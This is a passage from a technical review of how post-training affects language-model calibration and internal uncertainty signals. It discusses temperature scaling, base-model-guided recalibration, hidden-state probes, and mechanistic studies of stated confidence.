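A successful repair therefore shows that the model's confidence was too high, but does not necessarily show that its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model might give 99% to its answer on every two-choice question and be right 60% of the time. A temperature of 11.3 would lower every confidence to 60% and reduce ECE to zero, but AUROC would stay at 0.5.

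In a less extreme case from Liu's study, fitting a slope and an offset to token entropy (Platt scaling) reduced ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.182 to 0.021. This correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the signal remained about as weak as its AUROC of 0.599 suggests.

If post-training only rescaled the logits, a higher sampling temperature should restore some of the lost disagreement between samples. Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors and found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 reduced exact repetition in Mistral 7B from 68% to 44%, but the AUROC of sample agreement rose only from 0.535 to 0.548. In Liu's tests on 50 questions, the samples still agreed unanimously on 38% of the questions at a temperature of 1.5. These temperatures are below the 2.5 that Kadavath's team needed to correct an RLHF model's calibration on multiple-choice questions, so neither result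 rules out rescaling. But very high temperatures can make longer answers incoherent, so sampling may not recover the signal even where the logits still contain it.

### Repairs that use correct answers

Xiao and colleagues repaired calibration with further training, called calibration-aware fine-tuning, on multiple-choice questions with known answers from the subject of interest, such as medicine. The basic version trains the model to predict the correct letter. It can also train the model to predict the text of the question, so that the model learns more about the subject. This version reduced the ECE of several preference-trained models from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065.

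Too much of this training can make the model overconfident again. Xiao's team define a critical accuracy, the highest that a perfectly calibrated model of the same kind can reach. A model below it can in principle become calibrated without losing accuracy, but above it there's a trade-off between the two. For models trained beyond this point, they add a second term to the loss. The algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer, computes the accuracy in each bin, and trains the model to match its confidence to that accuracy, then repeats these steps with the updated model.

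This method is useful for developers, but it is weak evidence that the original signal survived. The fine-tuning changes the weights and uses the correct answers, so even a model whose uncertainty signal had been erased might improve by learning new facts or a new way to estimate its confidence. Temperature scaling with labels also uses correct answers, but it adjusts only one number and can't teach the model anything about individual questions. When it works, the error must have been fairly uniform.

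### Repairs that use the base model

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found a way to choose the temperature without knowing the correct answers. Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), adjusts the post-trained model's temperature to minimize the KL divergence between its probabilities and those of a base model. For example, if the base model assigns 70% to one answer on a two-choice question and the post-trained model assigns it 98%, a temperature of 4.6 makes their probabilities match.

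DACA uses only questions on which both models choose the same option. If a question has two options and the base model gives 30% to the one the post-trained model prefers, raising the temperature can lower the post-trained model's confidence toward 50% but never below it, so the best match is an infinite temperature. Luo's team prove a general version of this result for k options. The base model's 70% is its confidence in a different answer, so it is a poor guide to how confident the post-trained model should be in its own, and including such questions would make the post-trained model underconfident.

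On MMLU, this worked about as well as temperature scaling with labels. The figures are averages over the benchmark's 57 subjects:

| Post-trained model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, DACA | ECE, temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The labeled version was at a disadvantage because it had to fit a separate temperature for each subject with few labeled questions. DACA also reduced ECE from 0.310 to 0.052 when Qwen2.5 32B Instruct judged its own TruthfulQA answers by saying yes or no. With only two choices, the correction can't have changed how those judgments ranked the answers.

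Luo and colleagues also report that, after the correction, answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate. This helps a system with a fixed threshold, but it isn't evidence that the corrected scores better distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The correction lowers the scores, so fewer answers pass the threshold, and raising the threshold on the uncorrected scores would have much the same effect.

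DACA transfers only a single number from one model to the other, which reflects roughly how confident a calibrated model is on questions of this kind. The results for GPT-4o suggest that this doesn't recover the post-trained model's own lost uncertainty. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo's team used three small, unrelated base models. On medical questions, the base version of Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070, and Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did nearly as well.

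Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, extended the method to questions on which the two models disagree. They compared the models' predictions layer by layer. When the models chose the same answer, their intermediate predictions stayed similar, but the post-trained model was more confident at the end. When they chose different answers, their predictions separated sharply at an intermediate layer. The extended method, Dual-Align, finds that layer and chooses a temperature that also matches the two models on how evenly support for their answers is spread over the later layers.

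Dual-Align reduced ECE from 0.108 to 0.029 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 for a temperature fitted with labels. For Gemma 3 27B, it reduced ECE from 0.238 to 0.052, while DACA reduced it to 0.168. Dual-Align also uses information about the layers, but it still produces a single temperature. Its results therefore strengthen the case that rescaling can correct most of the calibration error, at least on multiple-choice questions. However, ECE doesn't measure how well the rescaled probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

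The Brier score gives some indication. For a perfectly calibrated confidence score,

Brier score = a(1 − a) − variance of the confidence

where a is accuracy. A model that gives every answer the same confidence has a variance of zero. If two models are equally accurate and both well calibrated, the one with the lower Brier score therefore separates its answers better. Luo and colleagues report Brier scores for the Tülu 3 checkpoints on medical questions, before and after applying DACA:

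| Stage | ECE: before | ECE: after | Brier score: before | Brier score: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

Without the correction, both measures are considerably worse after DPO. With it, all three checkpoints have almost the same Brier score, as we would expect if DPO and RLVR had mostly rescaled the probabilities and left their information intact. This interpretation requires the checkpoints to be about equally accurate, though a small difference wouldn't matter much, since raising accuracy a from 56% to 58% would lower a(1 − a) by just 0.003. The corrected scores are also still not perfectly calibrated. Because the comparison starts with the SFT model, it can't rule out that SFT had already weakened the signal.

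## What remains in the hidden states after post-training

Post-training leaves much of the relevant information in a model's hidden states. A linear map can turn the states of a post-trained model into far better calibrated confidence scores, and probes for related properties, such as whether a statement is true, usually work about as well after post-training as before. These results make complete erasure unlikely in the models tested. How much of the signal survives is unclear, because most experiments measured something close to a model's uncertainty about its own answers rather than that uncertainty itself.

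### Recovering the base model's confidence

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tried to recover lost calibration directly from hidden states. Their simpler method, BaseCal-ReEval, gives the post-trained model's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model assigns to its tokens. This means running a second full model for every answer. BaseCal-Proj estimates the same number from the post-trained model's own hidden states:

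1. The post-trained model answers 10,000 questions from a training set.
2. Both models read each question together with that answer. The researchers record each model's final-layer hidden state before every token of the answer.
3. They fit a linear map, Wh + b, that takes the post-trained model's state h as close as possible (in squared distance) to the base model's state at the same position.
4. For a new question, the post-trained model answers as usual. The map converts its hidden states, the base model's output layer turns the results into probabilities, and the average probability of the answer's tokens becomes the confidence score.

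Suppose the post-trained model answers "Thomas Jefferson" and assigns the two words probabilities of 97% and 99%, for an average confidence of 98%. If the mapped states and the base output layer give them 48% and 99% instead, the new confidence is 73.5%.

No step uses the correct answers. This is a real advantage over an ordinary probe, which can learn from its labels what kinds of questions are hard. The method reduced ECE considerably on TriviaQA:

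| Post-trained model | ECE, own token confidence | ECE, BaseCal-Proj | ECE, BaseCal-ReEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.027 |

The map also helped larger models, reducing ECE from 0.209 to 0.050 in Qwen2.5 72B. On three other sets of short-answer questions, it reduced ECE for all three models in the table but left it between 0.18 and 0.41. ECE was not much lower when running the base model itself (0.16 to 0.32), so most of the remaining error probably comes from the base model's scores, not the map.

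Tan's team also applied the method to the OLMo 2 checkpoints, again on TriviaQA:

| Stage | ECE, own token confidence | ECE, BaseCal-Proj |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.163 | 0.058 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.027 |
| RLVR | 0.212 | 0.031 |

The model's own calibration got worse at each stage of post-training, but the confidence produced by a simple linear map was better calibrated after DPO and RLVR than after SFT. If preference training had erased the information the map relies on, we would expect the opposite. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely destroy calibration information, since the map can recover it.

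### How much does the map itself contribute?

That conclusion is plausible, but some of the recovered calibration could come from the map or the borrowed output layer. Each hidden state in Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 numbers, so the map W has 12.8 million weights. The researchers fitted all of them to states from the base model, whereas temperature scaling fits a single number.

A map like this can also improve calibration without carrying any information about which answers are doubtful. When a least-squares fit can't predict the base model's state precisely, it predicts something closer to the average state. The gaps between logits then tend to shrink, which lowers confidence and would make an overconfident model look better calibrated.

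Multiplying a hidden state by a constant just before the output layer multiplies every logit by that constant, which has the same effect as changing the temperature. Tan's team tested how much this scale matters by fitting the map only to the angle between the two models' states, ignoring their length. This worked well on MMLU, with an ECE of 0.04 or less for all three models. On TriviaQA, ECE rose to 0.61 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.57 for OLMo. The method's success on free-form questions therefore depends largely on getting the states' length right, which is in effect a temperature.

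The paper reports no AUROC, which would measure how well the mapped confidence ranks answers, but its Brier scores allow an estimate. In the failed runs on TriviaQA, the Brier score almost equals ECE, which happens when a method gives nearly zero confidence to every answer. Both measures are then close to the model's accuracy, which puts accuracy at roughly 61–64% for Llama, 57% for OLMo and 50% for Qwen. For comparison, an uninformative method that always gives a confidence equal to the accuracy a has a Brier score of a(1 − a).

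| Model | Constant confidence (estimated) | Own confidence, temperature fitted with labels | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.185 | 0.192 | 0.179 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24–0.25 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.195 |

BaseCal-Proj clearly beats a constant confidence score, so the mapped confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. But the model's own token confidence does slightly better in all three cases once a single temperature corrects its scale. On TriviaQA, the map gets the scale roughly right without labels, but there is no sign that it recovers uncertainty that the outputs had lost. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training mostly rescales token confidence.

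The results on MMLU are more favorable to the map. For Llama, BaseCal-Proj and the labeled temperature both reached an ECE of about 0.03, but BaseCal-Proj had a Brier score of 0.150, compared with 0.202 for the labeled temperature. Since their calibration was about equal, this gap means that the mapped confidence separated right and wrong answers much better. Some of the gap may come from how each method computes its confidence, since DACA, which like the labeled temperature adjusts only a temperature, scored 0.180.

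The map also transfers well between datasets. When Tan's team fitted it on one dataset and used it on another, average ECE barely changed, while temperatures fitted with labels raised ECE by 0.089. So the map isn't just tuned to the model's accuracy on one dataset.

Tan and colleagues did not run three controls that would show where the calibration comes from. The first is to feed the post-trained model's states into the base output layer without a map, the second is to fit the same map to an unrelated model's states, and the third is to fit it to a network with random weights. If the map worked equally well on an unrelated model, it would probably be picking up the difficulty of the question, which any competent model's states reflect. This is a serious possibility, because unrelated base models were good enough to correct GPT-4o's temperature.

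### Do the hidden states know more than the outputs?

Researchers often find that a probe on the hidden states identifies the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. This doesn't always mean that the information was lost on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample.

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A and B, each right half the time. The model's logits are 0 for A and −2 for B when A is right, and 0 for A and −1 for B when B is right. The model always answers A, so a perfect probe would be right every time the model is wrong. But the logits contain the same information as the probe, because B's logit is enough to tell which answer is right. The model's confidence in A is 88% when A is right and 73% when it's wrong, so even its token confidence has an AUROC of 1.0.

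To test whether a model's outputs have lost a signal that remains in its hidden states, a study should compare a probe on the final hidden state with an equally simple probe on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia 1.4B, a small base model. Each prompt paired six names with items, added some distracting text and then asked for the item that belonged to one name. On 193 errors from the end of pretraining, the two probes had almost the same log loss (a difference of 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162). The interval is wide, and the study had only 20 training examples for each possible answer. Still, a successful probe on hidden states is not enough to show that the outputs have lost the signal.

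### Truth probes from the base model still work

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses probe transfer, fitting a probe to one model's hidden states and applying it unchanged to another's. If post-training had moved or removed the information, the transferred probe should fail.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B four worked examples and then a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France", which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. At one layer, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and computed a truth direction:

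t = average state for true statements − average state for false statements

The probe scores a new state h as σ(h·t). Du's team computed the direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table shows how many statements each probe classified correctly:

| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
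| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Miscellaneous facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On the instruct model, the base model's probe was always within four percentage points of the instruct model's own probe and did better on three of the six sets. On the SFT model from Tülu 3, the difference was at most about two points.

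A probe only shows that information is present, so Du and colleagues also tested whether the post-trained models respond to the base model's direction. Adding the direction t to the hidden state should push the answer toward TRUE, and subtracting it should push it toward FALSE. In the instruct model, its own direction achieved 62% to 88% of the largest possible shift, and the base model's direction achieved 66% to 90%. The model's later layers therefore still respond to the base model's direction much as they did before post-training.

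The method can detect changes from post-training. When Du's team used it to compute a direction for refusing requests, the base model's direction had little effect on the instruct model. Post-training had evidently built or rebuilt the refusal mechanism without changing the truth direction.

Their causal tracing maps, which show where each model retrieves a fact, correlated at 0.98 or higher between the base and instruct versions of Llama on every dataset. Inserting the base model's states for a fact into the post-trained model nearly always worked, though the reverse often failed. If confidence is mostly a by-product of recall, as Teplica's experiments suggested, these results are indirect evidence that the source of confidence survives post-training.

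### Judging a statement is not doubting an answer

Still, a truth probe measures something different from a model's uncertainty about its own answers. When a model labels a statement about Seattle, it is judging someone else's text about a fact it very likely learned in training. But when it answers an obscure question, it may produce a wrong answer that nothing it learned contradicts, and a truth probe could classify that answer as true. Lu's experiments suggest that this would be common, because the correctness probes often matched the model's own mistaken judgments.

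Accuracy on clear-cut statements also doesn't measure degrees of confidence. A model could lose every distinction between 60% and 90% certainty and still represent "Seattle is in France" as false. Another weakness is that the probe reads the hidden state just before the model writes TRUE or FALSE, so the direction may partly represent the upcoming word. That would explain why adding the direction changes the answer so reliably. It would also make the transfer between models less surprising, because both have to write the same two words.

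Two other studies extend the pattern to information that is only loosely related to correctness. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that probes fitted to base models sometimes also predicted answers that instruct models refuse to state. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared models' uncertainty with human uncertainty, including how much people disagreed on a question. Instruction tuning made the models' output probabilities match human uncertainty less well, but human-like uncertainty was easier to detect in the hidden states than in the logits. Disagreement among people mostly reflects how hard a question is, so this signal could survive even if the hidden states no longer indicated what the model itself knows.

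### Entropy neurons and the rise in confidence

Du's team tested whether entropy neurons could explain why the models became more confident even though the truth direction barely changed. These neurons sit in a model's last feed-forward layer and act like a built-in temperature control. An entropy neuron has large output weights, but it writes in directions that have little direct effect on the logits, so it hardly favors any token over another. It mainly makes the hidden state longer. The normalization step before the output layer then divides the state by this greater length, which shrinks all the logits together and lowers the model's confidence.

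To find these neurons, Du and colleagues projected each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary and computed the variance of the result:

LogitVar = Var( W_U w / (‖W_U‖ ‖w‖) )

Here w is the neuron's output weight vector and W_U is the output layer, with the norm of W_U taken separately for each token. A low variance means the neuron moves all the logits by similar amounts. The team picked the ten neurons with the lowest variance from the quarter with the largest weights. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same ten, with very similar values. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

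This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the comparison covers only the neurons' output weights, and a neuron's effect also depends on how strongly it is active. If post-training changed the earlier layers so that the same ten neurons were half as active, the model would become more confident with no change in any of the measured values. To rule this out, Du's team would have had to record the neurons' activity in both models, or switch the neurons off and compare the effect on confidence, but they did neither.

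### Is the information harder to read after post-training?

A probe trained on the pretrained model can fail on the post-trained model just because post-training rotated the hidden states, so fitting a separate probe to each model is a fairer test of erasure.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, made this comparison for truth with up to a million labels. Their statements came in pairs that differ only in the answer. One true statement is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and its false twin ends in "United States Marine Corps". The false answer is always true of someone else, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing implausible words. They report probe error, which is 1 − AUROC, for a linear probe at the last token of the prompt:

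| Model | 1,000 labels: base | 1,000 labels: post-trained | 1 million labels: base | 1 million labels: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.072 | 0.062 |

Post-training made the truth of a statement easier to read from the hidden states, especially with few labels. This is the opposite of the earlier concern that finding the signal might take a hundred times as many labels. With a million labels, the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints were within 0.002 of each other, so the improvement came from SFT, and neither DPO nor reinforcement learning undid it. With 1,000 labels, DPO improved the 7B model slightly further, from 0.16 to 0.14.

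Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. With 100,000 labels, the instruct version's probe error was 60% to 87% of the base version's at each of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Post-training may not always lower the error, however. The post-trained Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 that Wu and Wei predict for a 27B base model from the smaller Qwen3.5 models.

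The chat format may exaggerate the gain. Wu and Wei presented every statement as a user's message, even to base models, and read the hidden state at a formatting token just before the assistant's reply. Post-training uses this format heavily, so post-trained models probably collect the relevant information at that token much more than base models do. Comparing the models at the last word of the statement would be a useful check. As in Du's experiments, the probe is applied to statements that the model didn't write.

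Ravulapalli and Chadha compared refitted probes with the model's outputs at each stage of OLMo 2 7B, using their task of remembering which item belongs to which name. The base model failed 194 of 400 trials, and failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after SFT and then stayed level. The correlation between the probe's and the model's rankings of the candidates also rose, from 0.367 to 0.667. SFT therefore brought the outputs closer to what the hidden states contain, and preference training changed little. The result is evidence against the idea that preference training damages hidden information in general, although remembering an item from the prompt isn't the same as knowing how reliable an answer is.

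The same paper reports a less reassuring result for a version of OLMo 3 7B trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on code. Over 2,400 steps, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When probes were refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792. About half of the frozen probe's drop in accuracy therefore came from the probe no longer matching the model's states. The other half remained after refitting, which suggests that the information had become somewhat harder for a linear probe to read.

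That second half is uncertain because the paper's separate analysis of the same training run found no clear trend for refitted probes, even though the model's own accuracy at recalling one of ten items fell from 59% to 51%. The paper also lists gaps in the released code and data, so outsiders can't yet check which analysis is right. The run didn't involve preferences either. Still, reinforcement learning may have reduced the readable information in this case, and a researcher who used only a frozen probe would have overestimated the loss by a factor of two.

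### Confident errors without an early warning

The main contrary evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who looked inside the models for signs of trouble before the confident errors that post-training made so much more common. They used the logit lens, a technique that treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. It applies the last normalization step and the output layer to the state h_l at layer l:

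p_l = softmax( W_U · norm(h_l) )

The result shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Huang's team compared 500 confident errors with 500 confident correct answers from post-trained models. All had a final confidence of at least 95%, and the model repeated each error in at least five samples.

The right and wrong answers looked almost the same. In Mistral 7B, the gap between the two largest logits stayed near zero through the first 85% of the layers, and the entropy stayed above 2 nats. The gap then grew to more than 4 within about three layers. Wrong answers became dominant as late and as abruptly as right ones. The authors conclude that the hidden states give no early warning of a confident error.

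The lens did reveal one difference, in the rank of the correct answer. When the model was confidently right, the correct token ranked first 94.4% of the time. When it was confidently wrong, the correct token ranked first only 3.8% of the time and below fiftieth in more than a third of cases, so these errors usually weren't near misses. Huang's team add that linear probes on intermediate layers didn't find the correct answer either. But a model can have grounds for doubting its answer without knowing the right one, just as someone can be well aware of guessing the director of a film they have never heard of.

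It's also doubtful that this evidence shows an effect of post-training. Huang's team ran the same analysis on base models, including on all 97 confident errors from the base version of Mistral 7B. Those errors showed the same late surge, and the correct token ranked first about as rarely (4.1%). If base models give no early warning before confident errors either, post-training can't have removed it. Post-training instead changed how many errors are confident.

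The logit lens can also miss information that a probe would find, because it reads a hidden state only through the output layer, which is built to distinguish tokens. Suppose one coordinate of the state is +1 when the model has good evidence and −1 when it is guessing, and the output layer gives that coordinate zero weight. The lens then shows the same probabilities in both cases, but a linear probe can distinguish the two cases every time. Later layers could also use the coordinate.

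In Wu and Wei's experiments on Qwen2.5 base models, the best layer for reading whether a statement is true was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network, and the signal weakened after that. Huang's logit lens showed only diffuse predictions in the same region. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they show that diffuse logit lens predictions don't mean a layer is uninformative.

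Selecting answers with at least 95% confidence also makes an internal uncertainty signal harder to find. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 60% confidence, of which 300 are right, and another 500 with 97% confidence, of which 485 are right. Over all 1,000 answers, its confidence has an AUROC of 0.77. Among the answers above 95%, confidence is always 97%, so the AUROC is 0.5. The cutoff excludes any answer where internal doubt lowered the model's confidence below 95%, so the remaining errors are, almost by definition, the ones where that signal failed.

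Even in this selected group, output entropy partly separated right answers from wrong ones, so the final hidden state must carry at least that much information. The logit lens curves are averages over hundreds of answers, so they can nearly coincide even when individual answers differ in useful ways. Huang and colleagues have good evidence that many confident errors are hard to detect from the model's internal states, but not that those states contain no signal.

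### Gaps in the evidence

The most informative experiment would fit a separate probe to each checkpoint of one model family, from the base model through SFT and preference training, and measure how well each probe predicts whether its checkpoint's own answers are right. It would include answers at every level of confidence and report AUROC. The studies of OLMo and Llama come close, but Du's team, like Wu and Wei, used probes to classify given statements, Ravulapalli and Chadha used them to identify items in a prompt, and Tan's team measured calibration rather than discrimination.

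There is some evidence that a model-specific signal exists after post-training. Ashuach's team found the small advantage for a model's own hidden states on factual questions in instruction-tuned models. They didn't test the matching base models, so the advantage might have been larger before post-training.

The methods and models are limited too. The checkpoints that separate the training stages come from recipes that use DPO, so none of these experiments isolates RLHF with a separate reward model, the method behind GPT-4's calibration plot. The largest models tested have about 72 billion parameters, which is below frontier scale. Tan and colleagues note that their results may not extend to reasoning models or to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. These studies also did not test very long reinforcement learning. That matters more for erasure than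 the limit on model size, because the only hint of a loss after refitting came from a reinforcement learning run of just 2,400 steps.

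## Why stated confidence departs from the internal signal

The confidence percentages that models write are only weakly related to their internal uncertainty signals. This seems to be true of base models too, so preference training probably didn't create the gap, though it does raise the percentages. Short training runs can make stated confidence far more informative, but it is hard to tell whether they bring out information the model already had or teach it something new.

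### How a model produces a confidence statement

A model that writes "Confidence: 95%" could evaluate the question and answer from scratch when it reaches the request for a rating, or it could evaluate the answer while writing it and retrieve the result later.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested both possibilities on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained, in order, a TriviaQA question, the model's short answer, a line break, instructions for choosing a confidence level, and a final colon. The hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions, which come later. If changing this state changes the confidence rating, the model must have stored something about its answer before it reached the instructions.

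In the first intervention, steering, the team computed the average difference between hidden states for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it at one position. Doing this at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or the token just before the answer.

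For activation patching, the team replaced the answer tokens with averages from 100 other questions, which removed the information about what the model had answered. The model's confidence rating fell to the lowest level. The team then restored the original hidden state at a single position and layer. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 recovered part of the lost confidence, and restoring it at the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it. The colon result is less informative because the output layer computes the rating directly from that position. In the reverse test, the team left the answer intact and replaced the state at one position with an average over confident and unconfident answers. Replacing the state at either the line break or the colon partly disrupted the ratings.

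These results could also mean that the line break stores the answer itself rather than an evaluation of it. To test this, the team swapped line-break states between questions. When a high-rated question received the state from a low-rated one, its rating fell by more than in swaps between two high-rated questions. Giving a low-rated question the state from a high-rated one raised its rating.

Finally, they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) between selected positions. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer, in earlier layers, changed about 20%. Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line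 break, and then to the colon.

This is probably not the only route. Each cut left most ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, separating the colon from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the instruction tokens in between passed the information along. Kumaran and colleagues call the route dominant but not exclusive. They found similar results in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. A follow-up study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), used the same patching method on models checking their own answers and points to the same position.

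The stored evaluation contains more information than the token probabilities. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran's team conclude that the model's evaluation of its answer is richer than token probabilities alone. But stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the extra variance explained by the hidden state may therefore come from influences unrelated to correctness.

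### Components that inflate stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a network that make its ratings too high. They had Qwen2.5 3B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct answer factual questions and then rate each answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place and everything else unchanged. They measured each model's leaning toward high ratings as

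leaning = average logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

Inserting the correct answer sometimes raised this number and sometimes lowered it. The team focused on cases where it fell sharply, meaning the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference between the two versions. The estimate multiplies the change in a component's output by how sensitive the leaning toward high ratings is to that change. Keeping only the top 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning. The most important components were feed-forward layers in the middle and late parts of the network, along with a few attention heads, and they were largely the same across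 three datasets.

To reduce overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues intervened on the top ten components in two ways while the model rated its answers. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with its average from conversations containing the correct answer, and steering shifted the output by an adjustable amount. On PopQA, mean ablation lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, and steering lowered Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111.

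These are large improvements in calibration, but they don't necessarily make the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score helps to distinguish the two, because it splits into two parts:

Brier score = (average confidence − accuracy)² + variance of (confidence − outcome)

Llama's Brier score fell from 0.495 to 0.161 after the intervention. If the model was overconfident at every level, the first part of the score, the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.325 (0.570²) to almost zero, while the second part fell only from 0.170 to 0.161. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from lower ratings overall. A model that is right 20% of the time could get almost the same scores by writing "20" after every answer. In Qwen, the second part fell from about 0.19 to between 0.12 and 0.13, so steering may have improved individual ratings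 as well as their average.

In Llama, the components seem to set the general level of confidence, with little sign that they suppress a more accurate signal. Both main models are instruction-tuned, so the experiments can't show whether post-training created these components or the base models already had them.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar propose a geometric explanation for the gap. They compared their accuracy probe for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with a second linear probe. The second probe predicted the rating that the model would give when asked how confident it was of solving a problem, without solving it. This probe explained up to 85% of the variance in the ratings. To compare the two probes, they computed the cosine similarity of the weight vectors:

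cos = (w_accuracy · w_stated) / (‖w_accuracy‖ ‖w_stated‖)

The cosine between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

This number alone is weak evidence that the two signals are unrelated. It shows that the probes don't share a direction, but two random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Perpendicular probes can also produce identical outputs. For example, if two coordinates of the hidden state always hold the same value, one probe can read the first coordinate and the other the second.

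Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests with ten directions for each signal. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the probe for stated confidence with 96% to 99% of its explained variance. Removing the ten directions for stated confidence left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The two sets were about as far apart as random directions, but their best-matched combinations still correlated at up to 0.40. The signals appear to be mostly separate but weakly connected.

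The connection also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a second pair of directions by subtracting average hidden states, for instance the average for low ratings from the average for high ratings. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between these directions reached 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But they recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so asking for a solution seems to be enough to cause the reversal.

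In a separate experiment, they changed what models said about their confidence. They gave base models the same questions with different instructions, some of which told the model to assume it was probably wrong. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. Averaging these differences over questions gave a steering vector. Adding it to the hidden states raised the stated confidence of the base models, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The same vectors also worked in the instruction-tuned versions:

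| Instruction-tuned model | Average stated confidence, steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

Miao and Ungar suggest that instruction-tuned models are overconfident because they fail to read out an uncertainty signal they still have. The transfer experiment doesn't test this, since its vector represents stated confidence, not accuracy. The vector is built from differences between ratings of the same question, and telling the model to sound cautious hardly changes its chance of solving that question, so the design excludes most information about accuracy. The experiment does show that post-training preserved a direction that controls how confident the model says it is. Testing whether post-training also preserved the accuracy signal requires probes fitted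 to correctness.

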